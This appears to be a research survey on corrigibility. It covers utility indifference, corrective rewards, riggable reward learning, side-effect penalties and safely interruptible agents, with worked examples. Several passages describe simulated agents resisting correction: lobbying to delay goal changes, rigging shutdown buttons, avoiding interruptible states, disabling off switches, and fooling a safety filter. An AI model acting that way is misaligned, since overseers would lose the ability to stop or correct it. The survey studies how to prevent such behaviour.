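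Developers can also collect new data. Li and colleagues' proposed method replaces the outdated model with the current one whenever the effective sample size falls below half. In the larger model, this prevented collapses that limiting the weights alone did not prevent. A hospital can't refresh its data so easily, because it would have to treat patients under the new policy before knowing whether that policy was safe.

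## Making an agent indifferent to an event it can influence, from 2010

Off-policy evaluation uses an assumed policy to predict accurately. AI safety researchers have also used assumed policies to control an agent's preferences. Suppose an AI system should stop work when someone presses a button. The system can usually achieve more of its goal by carrying on, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If engineers reward it for stopping, it may instead have a reason to make people press the button. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the aim as a switch that changes the system's goal, where the system has a reason to keep the switch working but no reason to press or block it.

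### Compensation for being stopped

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simulated AI agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, which give it a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, which give it 1 each. After the sixth step, people who no longer want petrol cars press a button, and each new petrol car then gives the agent −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people to press the button later or earlier.

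With these rewards, the agent lobbies for delay. The engineers could try to prevent this by raising the reward for electric cars after the press. In one set of simulations, the agent delayed the press when that reward was 1.5 and brought the press forward when the reward was 2.5. It did not lobby when the reward was 2, because each step was then worth the same before and after the press.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a more general result about agents that can accept a loss of utility to change the probability that their shutdown button is pressed. If the reward for shutting down is too low, such an agent will accept the loss to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept the loss to cause it. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people press it. A reward that is right at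 first may also become wrong. If the agent wins a lottery and can suddenly achieve much more, the reward becomes too low and the agent again has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a rule that adjusts an agent's compensation to its prospects. He imagines an AI whose goal is too complicated for people to understand. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. Ordinarily, the AI would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent to the explosion, its simplest plan would be to leave all three alone, and people could then destroy it.

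In a version of this scheme, pressing the detonator triggers a quantum measurement, and the explosives go off unless the measurement gives one very unlikely result. Let $E$ be all the courses of events that share the same history up to the measurement. In $E_1$ the explosives go off, and in $E_0$ they fail. The AI's original *utility*, $u$, is a number that measures how good a course of events is by its goal. Armstrong leaves $u$ unchanged in $E_0$ and replaces it in $E_1$ with

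$$v=u-U(E_1)+U(E_0),$$

where $U$ is the average utility of a set. If the AI expects 60 when the explosives fail and 0 when they go off, the rule adds 60 to the second case. The AI then expects 60 either way, and Armstrong proves that its decisions before the measurement do not depend on the probability of an explosion. The engineers can apply the rule without understanding $u$.

Armstrong preferred a quantum event partly because its probability would stay constant and could not fall to zero. If the AI became certain that the explosives would go off, $U(E_0)$ would be an average over impossible events, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

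The AI now calculates as if the explosives will always fail. It would accept a bet in which it gains 1 if they fail and loses 1,000 if they go off, because the compensation cancels the loss. It may still want to keep people from pressing the detonator. The rule compares a successful detonation with a failed one, and after a failure people would presumably try again. If the AI could expect 100 when nobody presses the detonator, a press still leaves it with 40 less.

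### Pressing the button when luck is bad

Soares and colleagues instead compare a press with no press. Their agent takes an action $a$, observes whether people have pressed the button, and then acts once more. Let $U_N$ be its normal utility, and let $U_S$ be a utility that favours shutting down. If people don't press the button, the agent gets $U_N$. If they do, it gets $U_S$ plus

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a].$$

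The agent shuts down after a press, because $f$ doesn't depend on its last action. Beforehand, its expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$ whether or not people press the button, so it won't give up any utility merely to change the probability of a press.

But the agent may gain by changing the circumstances in which a press happens. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. After tails, the agent gets compensation based on that average, so it expects 10 if it builds the arm. An agent that can't build an arm could commit itself to destructive acts after bad luck, so that people press the button for it.

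Telling the agent to treat the probability of a press as fixed doesn't solve this. Suppose its reward is calculated as if "press" and "no press" were equally likely whatever it does. The agent can buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arrange for the button to stay unpressed only if the ticket wins. It then calculates its chance of winning as one half.

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of an agent that follows evidential decision theory and leaves a kitten alone to avoid evidence of a parasite. They suggest that the agent might do better to consider what would happen if the button were not pressed, rather than what is true in the cases where it is not pressed.

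They found another problem, which they thought was harder to fix. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but only by doing slightly worse at its normal goal. It won't do this, because if the machines keep running after a press, $U_S$ falls but the compensation rises to make up for it. The agent is indifferent to the press, so it has no reason to make sure that a press works.

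### Events an agent can rig

A button press is usually riggable, since the agent's policy affects its probability. Engineers can safely give an agent one reward if an *unriggable* event happens, such as a fair coin landing heads, and another if it doesn't. If they do this with a riggable event, the agent has a reason to bring about whichever outcome gives more reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot at a concert where half the guests are adults and half are teenagers. A guest looks the right age two-thirds of the time. At the door, the robot can give a guest a wristband, refuse one, or check the guest's ID, which loses it 1. A human also checks one guest in a hundred at random. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without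 one.

If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look adult, half of the guests end up with one. It makes a mistake with a third of guests, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so its average reward is

$$\frac12-\frac1{300}=\frac{149}{300}\approx0.50.$$

If it gives everyone a wristband, the human catches it with one guest in 200, who then gets no drink. Its average reward is

$$\frac{199}{200}-\frac1{200}=\frac{99}{100}.$$

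The robot therefore gives wristbands to all the teenagers and sells drinks to nearly all of them. On its own, either part of the reward would lead to sensible behaviour. But at the door, the robot can predict that it will later serve anyone with a wristband, so each extra wristband is worth almost 1 to it.

### What would have happened under another policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first solution is the *policy counterfactual*. The robot's reward at the bar now depends on $Y$, whether the guest *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID, instead of on whether the guest has one. Under that default policy, every adult gets a wristband and no teenager does, so $Y$ means that the guest is an adult, which the robot can't change.

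The robot now gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a teenager. It serves the guests who look like adults, which gives it an average of 1/6. If it gave everyone a wristband, it would still decline to serve those who look young and have passed no human check, so it would only risk more penalties, and its average would fall by 1/300.

Always checking ID would be a bad policy for the robot, because it would lose 1 on every guest at the door. But the robot only has to work out what would have happened under that policy, not follow it. To do this, it needs a good enough model of the world, and somebody has to choose a suitable default.

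A drawback is that people can no longer steer the agent through the actual event. Suppose an agent's goal depends on whether people would have pressed a stop button if it had done nothing. If the agent then floods a building and people press the button, its goal doesn't change, because nobody would have pressed the button if the agent had done nothing. People often want to stop a machine because of something it has done, so this is a serious limitation for a stop button.

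A *causal counterfactual* lets the actual event keep its influence. In the concert example, the robot gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a teenager, but only if the human has checked the guest. At the bar, the robot usually can't tell whom the human has checked. However, any checked guest who still has a wristband must be an adult, because the human removes the wristbands of teenagers who fail the check. The robot therefore serves guests with wristbands and refuses the others.

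At the door, the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, because it can't change the guests' ages or influence whom the human checks. The method works only if the robot remains unsure whether a check has happened. If it knew that the human had not checked a guest, serving that guest would no longer affect its reward.

One can also multiply the robot's whole reward by 1 if the human has checked the guest and by 0 otherwise. The robot then acts as if the human checks everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this *effective disbelief*. They prove that if an event is unriggable and an agent's reward is the same constant whenever the event happens, the agent will act as if the event were impossible. It can still forecast the event correctly, but the forecast no longer affects its choices.

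### Paying for a change of goal

Engineers may want an agent to pursue one reward, $R$, and later switch to another, $R'$, without resisting or hastening the change. Suppose the agent would have followed policy $\pi$ under the old goal and will follow $\pi'$ under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke give it a one-off *corrective reward* just after the switch, at history $h$:

$$C=W(\pi,R,h)-W(\pi',R',h),$$

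where $W$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward under the stated policy and goal. The first term pays the agent for what it gives up, and the second takes away what it expects to gain.

The correct size of the payment depends on which policies the agent assumes. Suppose the parcel driver earns £100 if the parcel arrives today and nothing otherwise. While the driver is on the motorway, before the junction, the firm may call the driver back for a flat fee of £20. This driver pays the toll 30% of the time and knows it, so carrying on is worth £56.50. The table shows what happens if the firm bases its payment on different assumptions:

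| Assumption about the junction | Corrective payment | Total if recalled | Effect on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy (tunnel 30% of the time) | £36.50 | £56.50 | indifferent |
| Optimal continuation (tunnel) | £75 | £95 | wants a recall |
| Default policy (never pay tolls) | £20 | £40 | wants to avoid a recall |

If the driver wrongly expected to take the tunnel, only the £75 payment would produce indifference. The payment therefore has to match the agent's own forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) defines the correction by the agent's own valuation and treats all indifference methods as cases of this formula. If only the policy changes, the correction is zero for an agent such as a Q-learner, because its estimates don't depend on the policy it is following. This matters for interrupting agents while they learn.

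For agents that maximise expected reward, Armstrong and O'Rourke use two assumptions about the agent's future policy in the same formula. They value the old goal, $R$, as if the agent would keep pursuing it optimally, and the new goal, $R'$, by the policy the agent will actually follow. They prove that the agent then acts optimally for $R$ before the switch and for $R'$ afterwards.

In the concert example, the switch comes between the door and the bar. The robot expects to earn 1 from a guest with a wristband, so the correction subtracts 1. Before the switch, a wristband therefore has no net value to the robot, and only the penalties at the door affect its choice. The average penalty is 1/300 for sorting guests by appearance and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband, so it sorts them. At the bar, the correction has already been applied, and the robot serves guests with wristbands as before.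 One weakness is that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to preserve it.

### A balancing term and the future it assumes

Holtman applied the same idea to the car factory, with a correction that the agent calculates from the state of the world when people change its goal. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends this to a terminal through which people can replace the agent's goal as often as they like. If they replace goal $p$ with goal $i$ in state $s$, the agent receives a *balancing term*

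$$V^*_p(s)-V^*_i(s).$$

Here $V^*_p(s)$ is the highest value the agent could expect under the old goal $p$ if it ignored the change and kept pursuing $p$, and $V^*_i(s)$ is the highest value it could expect under the new goal. Both values are for an agent that acts optimally from $s$ onward.

Without the balancing term, the factory agent lobbied at every lobbying strength above zero that Holtman tested. With the term, it never lobbied, and people changed its goal after the sixth step as planned.

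The balancing term also reduces the agent's motive to gamble and then press the button if it loses. In another simulation, the agent could stake one step's production of ten cars on a gamble that produced 20 if it won and none if it lost. It could also build a mechanical arm that would press the button after a loss. With a correction modelled on Soares and colleagues' formula, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%. With Holtman's correction, it gambled only when the chance was at least 50%, because it calculates the correction after the gamble and so isn't compensated for the lost cars. It was still willing to build the arm along with a fair gamble, since the arm took no resources to build. Holtman suggests making sure that such devices require a lot of resources.

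#### When people respond to the assumed future

In a second version of the factory, the balancing term fails because of the future it assumes. If people change the agent's goal and it keeps building petrol cars, they conclude after three steps that it is faulty and destroy the equipment for making petrol cars. The agent can delay this by lobbying.

The real agent obeys the change, so the attack never happens. But $V^*_p$ describes an imaginary agent that ignores the change, and people would attack that agent's factory. The balancing term therefore compensates the real agent with less than it could have earned if people had left its goal alone. At some intermediate lobbying strengths, from 0.4 to 0.8 of a step per act, the real agent lobbied to delay the change. At strengths of 1 or more it didn't, apparently because the imaginary agent could hold off the attack almost indefinitely, which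 made the compensation nearly complete.

As in the Lucas critique, the outcome depends on how people respond to the agent's policy. Holtman points out that the agent can satisfy Soares and colleagues' conditions and still have this motive to lobby.

The agent could also increase its compensation by lowering $V^*_i$, the other half of the balancing term, without lowering what it actually earns. In an early version of Holtman's design, the hypothetical agent stored its goal in a different form than the real agent did. The real agent could build a device that detected the hypothetical form and slowed down electric car production only in that case. A revised formula uses the same stored goal in both cases, so such a device can't distinguish them.

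#### Planning as if the goal will never change

With the balancing term, the agent always chooses the action it would choose if its current goal were permanent. Holtman calls this *bureaucratic blindness* and compares it to an agency that keeps approving subsidies under an old policy until the day a new one takes effect. The agent doesn't prepare for a change of goal, even if its model of the world predicts the change perfectly.

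In one simulation, the agent could interrupt production at step 6 to build extra equipment for petrol cars. It did so, but people changed its goal before it had used the equipment. In another, the equipment for electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent maintained it at step 3. The agent skipped the maintenance because its goal then favoured petrol cars, but by step 10 it needed the equipment. Holtman's remedy is to add to each goal a penalty for neglecting equipment that a later goal might need. This works only if people can foresee what the agent should preserve.

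Hudson's corrigibility transformation of 2025 also values actions as if the agent's goal will not change, but assumes that the agent will refuse the change.

### Learning a goal without choosing the answer

People may also want an agent to learn its goal from them while it works. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child would get a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the right career, and 1 for becoming a doctor if that is. The child accepts whichever answer comes first. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

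This learning process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if asking lowered the reward by 1 whichever career was right, because 9 is more than 1. The child would knowingly do worse on both goals to end up with the easier one.

Let $P(R\mid h_n)$ be the probability that the process gives to goal $R$ after the complete history $h_n$. The process is *unriggable* if the average goal,

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h,\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,R,$$

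is the same for every policy $\pi$ after every history $h$. For example, if each parent independently gives either answer with probability 1/2, the child expects an even mixture of the two goals whichever parent it asks.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the average of the two goals hasn't changed. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program swaps them.

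Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right goal, or its probability, and the agent's actions only help it learn those facts. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one just tells the child which answer is right. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the agent estimates what it would have learned under a default policy. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope during the next hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written if they had never switched it on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because doing so gives it no evidence about what that reward would have been.

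The researchers tested this in a small grid containing a mother, a father, money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 if banker was the right career, reaching the stethoscope gave 1 if doctor was right, and each move subtracted 0.1. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, or gave each career a probability of 1/2 if it asked neither. A counterfactual agent used the default policy of going to the mother, so its goal was whichever career she would name. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The results below are averages for the best policies the agents learned.

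| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each independently random | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random, but always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents and went for the money, because either parent would have told it to become a doctor. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

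These results show how the formula works, but they depend largely on treating the mother as the right authority. If the father's answer were correct, the same counterfactual agent would learn the wrong goal whenever the parents disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, people must decide in advance what counts as asking, who counts as a parent, and which default policy to use.

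### Penalties for side effects

A default policy can also help an agent avoid doing damage that its goal doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the world is from a comparison state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They consider three comparison states.

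The agent compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This makes it responsible for changes that other people cause. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer who will eat it. Eating can't be undone, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to preserve the starting state.

With **inaction from the start** as the baseline, the agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

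**Inaction from the latest step.** The agent compares its latest action with doing nothing at that step, taking its earlier actions as given. Once it has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. To catch delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would follow from the action and from doing nothing if it did nothing afterwards. It would therefore get a penalty for putting a vase on the belt even if the vase would not break until several steps later.

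This last comparison fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no added penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Comparing with a policy of following the road would solve this, but engineers would need to find a suitable default for each task.

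The result also depends on how the agent measures the difference between the two states. A simple measure is whether it can get back to the comparison state. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many possibilities the agent has lost:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

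$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent could get from $x$ to $s$ if it took the best route. The penalty therefore assumes a default policy to determine the comparison state and an optimal policy to determine what the agent could still reach from there.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to move a box that blocked its way, and the shortest route pushed the box into a corner from which it could never retrieve it. The table gives the results for relative reachability when states that take longer to reach count for less:

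| Comparison state | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi | safe | safe |
| Inaction from the start | safe | puts the vase back | safe |
| Inaction from the latest step | safe | safe | safe |

With the simpler measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner regardless of the comparison state. *Attainable utility*, which measures how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals, also did well in all three worlds when the comparison state was inaction from the latest step. When relative reachability ignored how long states took to reach, inaction from the start worked too, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so created no penalty for the agent to undo.

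These were favourable conditions. The agents had a perfect simulator to tell them what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also chose the value of $\beta$ that did best on a score that included safety and was hidden from the agents. If engineers could calculate such a score for a real task, they could reward the agent for it directly.

Another test let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Penalties were measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. Agents penalized only for losing possibilities disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in what they could achieve, including gains, left it alone. The stricter penalty can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

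## Agents that can be interrupted, from 2016

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) changed what an agent learns from being stopped, without changing its reward as corrective rewards do. They studied agents that learn by trial and error while people watch, ready to press a stop button.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets nothing for the trip. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have in effect changed its task.

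If engineers try to solve this by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records, they can mislead the robot in another way. Suppose people step in whenever the robot begins to slip on a ramp. If the engineers delete those trips, the remaining records show the robot never slipping on the ramp.

### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong keep the records but treat the interruption as something the agent does. When a person presses the button, the agent temporarily switches to an *interruption policy*, such as standing still or going indoors. The world still responds to each action in the same way. The world model $\mu$ therefore contains no interruptions, and the agent can estimate its future reward with a continuation policy that also contains none.

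Let $\pi$ be the agent's ordinary policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the interruption policy. $I(h)$ is 1 if the history $h$ calls for an interruption, for example because someone has just pressed the button, and 0 otherwise. The agent then acts according to

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys a press at step $t$. The engineers build it into the agent, and it must rise towards 1 over time.

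An agent is *safely interruptible* if its ordinary policy $\pi$ becomes optimal for the task without interruptions, even though the agent learns from a history full of them. More exactly, the definition compares the value of following $\pi$ from each point in the interrupted agent's history with the value of the best policy, assuming no further interruptions. For every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there must be a sequence of $\theta_t$ that makes the gap between these values shrink to zero.

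### Two states, one of them without a button

A small example shows why an agent that correctly predicts its interruptions can fail this test. The agent starts in state 1 and discounts rewards by half for each further step. Action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. Action *a* gives 1 and takes it to state 2, where *a* again gives 1. People can interrupt the agent only in state 2, where an interruption makes it take *b* for a reward of 0.

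If nobody interrupts, always choosing *a* is best and is worth

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2.$$

Now suppose the agent obeys an interruption in state 2 with probability $\theta$. Even if every reward after the second step is 1, choosing *a* is worth at most

$$1+\tfrac12(1-\theta)+\tfrac12,$$

which is 1.75 when $\theta$ is one half, and less when $\theta$ is higher. Staying in state 1 and always choosing *b* is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. An agent that takes its interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it.

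This agent forecasts accurately and gets as much reward as it can in a world with interruptions. But if the interruptions stopped, it would still choose 1.8 when it could have 2. Orseau and Armstrong use the example to prove that the best policy for an agent that expects interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and a repaired Sarsa

Q-learning calculates the value of the next state from its best action, so it gives state 2 in the example a value of 2. In state 1, the value of *a* is then $1+\tfrac12\times2=2$ and the value of *b* is $0.9+\tfrac12\times2=1.9$, so the agent chooses *a*. Interrupting the agent in state 2 gives it experience of *b* but doesn't lower its estimate for *a*.

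Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent using Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions:

1. The task has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and rewards are bounded.
2. The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed.
3. Even with the interruptions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
4. Outside interruptions, the agent eventually stops exploring and takes the action with the highest estimate.
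5. The probability of obeying an interruption rises to 1.

Sarsa fails because it estimates the next state's value from the action the agent actually takes there. If the agent often has to take *b* in state 2, Sarsa's estimate for entering that state falls, and the agent learns to stay in state 1.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing one term in Sarsa's update rule. After arriving in a state, the agent draws an action from its ordinary policy and uses that action's value in the update, even if an interruption makes it do something else. They call the new rule *Safe-Sarsa* and prove that it is safely interruptible under the same conditions. The agent still uses its own policy to forecast, including exploratory moves, but leaves out the actions that interruptions force on it.

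### The price of the guarantee

An agent that always obeyed the button might never learn its task. If people stopped the warehouse robot every time it went outside, it would never find out what carrying a box is worth. The robot therefore has to ignore some presses, at least early on.

One of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient works as follows, with its constants set to 1. On the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and ignores a press with probability $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose the state offers two actions, people press the button on every visit, and the interruption always makes the agent take the same one. Once the agent prefers that action anyway, it tries the other only if it ignores the press, explores and happens to pick it. The probability is

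$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\times\frac1{\sqrt n}\times\frac12=\frac1{2n}.$$

These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent tries the action infinitely often, but only about seven times in the first million visits. It has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a press on the hundredth visit and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. Smaller constants would make the agent more obedient but slow its learning further. People would rarely press the button on every visit, so a real agent could probably obey more often and still learn.

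The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so an agent may still avoid interruptions while its estimates are poor. The first condition excludes environments where damage can be permanent, because a robot that breaks its stop button beyond repair can't return to a state in which the button works.

The agent also has no reason to protect the button. A robot that plans as if nobody will ever press the button may drive over the button's cable if that is the shortest way to the boxes. Soares and colleagues' agent had the same fault when it wrote software for machines that kept running after someone pressed the button.

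Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run. This agent follows the best policy for the first model on a list that fits everything it has seen, with occasional bursts of random exploration. It is safely interruptible in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, in the weaker sense that the average gap over time shrinks to zero. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down. It does show that not every very capable learner must resist. It is weaker evidence about agents that learn in other ways, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safe.

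They also pointed out that their assumption is wrong for scheduled interruptions. If people switch the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish its task beforehand. A robot that assumes it will never be interrupted will set off to fetch a box at 1:59. Holtman's factory agent, which planned as if its goal would never change, was unprepared for the same reason.

### The off switch and the whisky

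In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested learning agents on small grids, two of which are relevant to interruption. In the *off-switch* grid, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The agent can first take a detour over a button that disables the interruption. The detour lowers its reward by 4, but without it, half of the agent's runs end with a total of −100. An agent that maximises reward therefore presses the button, while a safely interruptible one ignores it.

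The researchers trained two programs, Rainbow and A2C, 20 times each for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. A2C is an on-policy method that directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow needed a small change to get this result. When the agent tries to move left and the interruption makes it move up into a wall, the program has to record "up" as the action. If the program records "left", the agent learns that moving left from that square leaves it in place, as if there were an obstacle. The interruption then becomes part of the world model, and Q-learning cannot filter it out.

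In the *whisky and gold* grid, ignoring such changes does harm. An agent on its way to gold worth 50 can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5. After that, 90% of its moves are random, and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the state after drinking as if it would then follow the best policy and walk straight to the gold, even though most of its moves would be random. With Sarsa's update in place of its own, Rainbow learned to walk round the flask.

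Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps and estimates the rest. Three steps of the agent's actual behaviour were enough for it to quickly learn to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues used one step to keep this effect out of the comparison.

### Which next action the update assumes

Leike and colleagues explained these results by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this label doesn't predict what an agent will do. They defined a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task with one addition, a function

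$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s).$$

This is the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary task it equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. It differs when a supervisor overrides the agent, a motor breaks, or whisky makes the agent stagger. The probability can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent's program before letting the agent act.

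In such a task, "the agent's next action" can mean either the action drawn from its policy or the action it carries out. Langlois and Everitt call Sarsa *Virtual Sarsa* when it uses the first and *Empirical Sarsa* when it uses the second. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa. Both versions are on-policy, but they lead to different behaviour.

They compared these with Q-learning and with an *evolution strategy*, which tries many variations of a policy and moves towards those that earn the most total reward. They ran each method 15 times on a smaller version of the whisky grid in which the random moves did more harm. The table shows the behaviour each method had learned after 100 million steps, judged by the agent's most likely move at its first decision.

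| Method | Next action assumed in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's own policy | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one carried out | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | none; it compares total rewards | yes | no |

The agents that leave the switch alone also drink the whisky, for the same reason. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa calculate the value of a state as if the agent will be free to carry out its later choices, so the prospect of interruption or drunkenness doesn't lower that value. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy take both into account.

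Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the unmodified task, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This extends the earlier theorem from interruptions to any change in the agent's actions. In practice, Virtual Sarsa was less steady. Its probability of disabling the switch rose towards the end of training, and some runs went back and forth, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed.

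There may be no policy for Empirical Sarsa to converge to. In one example, the environment replaces an action only if the agent is certain to choose it, so every policy looks worse than some alternative by its own estimates. The officials who imposed distancing whenever the forecast passed one half caused the same problem. Even when Empirical Sarsa converges, it accounts for interference with later actions but not with the present one, whereas an evolution strategy accounts for both. A third task, which simulated oversight, confirmed that the methods respond differently to a supervisor.

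#### Choosing what the agent will ignore

Engineers can get the desired behaviour in both grids if the program records the action the agent carried out for interruptions, but the action the agent chose for whisky. The records will then show that after drinking, choosing to move right often takes the agent somewhere else. Using Q-learning, the agent will learn this as a fact about the world and learn to avoid the flask.

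This works only if the change depends on just the current state and what the policy would do there. A supervisor who examines the agent's whole policy can't be represented as a feature of one square on the grid. Engineers also have to recognise each kind of change in advance, because an agent that ignores all changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

The alternative has risks too. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which people trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce situations that fooled the filter.

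### Several agents at once

One agent can also learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam still has full control of his car, but when there is snow on the road he no longer dares to brake.

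Making each car safely interruptible on its own wouldn't prevent this, because Adam's braking is part of the environment for Bob's car. There may also be no single optimal policy, because the best way for each car to drive depends on how the other drives. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require instead that the agents keep exploring, and that what an agent learns from a given situation and action not depend on how often people interrupt.

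Agents that use Q-learning meet this requirement if each sees what all the others do and estimates a value for every combination of actions, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 when they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and interruptions keep making the second agent choose 1. The first agent finds that choosing 0 rarely brings a reward, and can't tell that the interruptions are the reason.

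The proposed remedy is to signal to every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to discard those steps. The warning about deleting records doesn't apply here, because the interruption depends only on the situation before the agents act, not on how the step turns out. Discarding the step therefore doesn't remove bad outcomes more often than good ones. The warning would apply if people stepped in after the robot began to slip.

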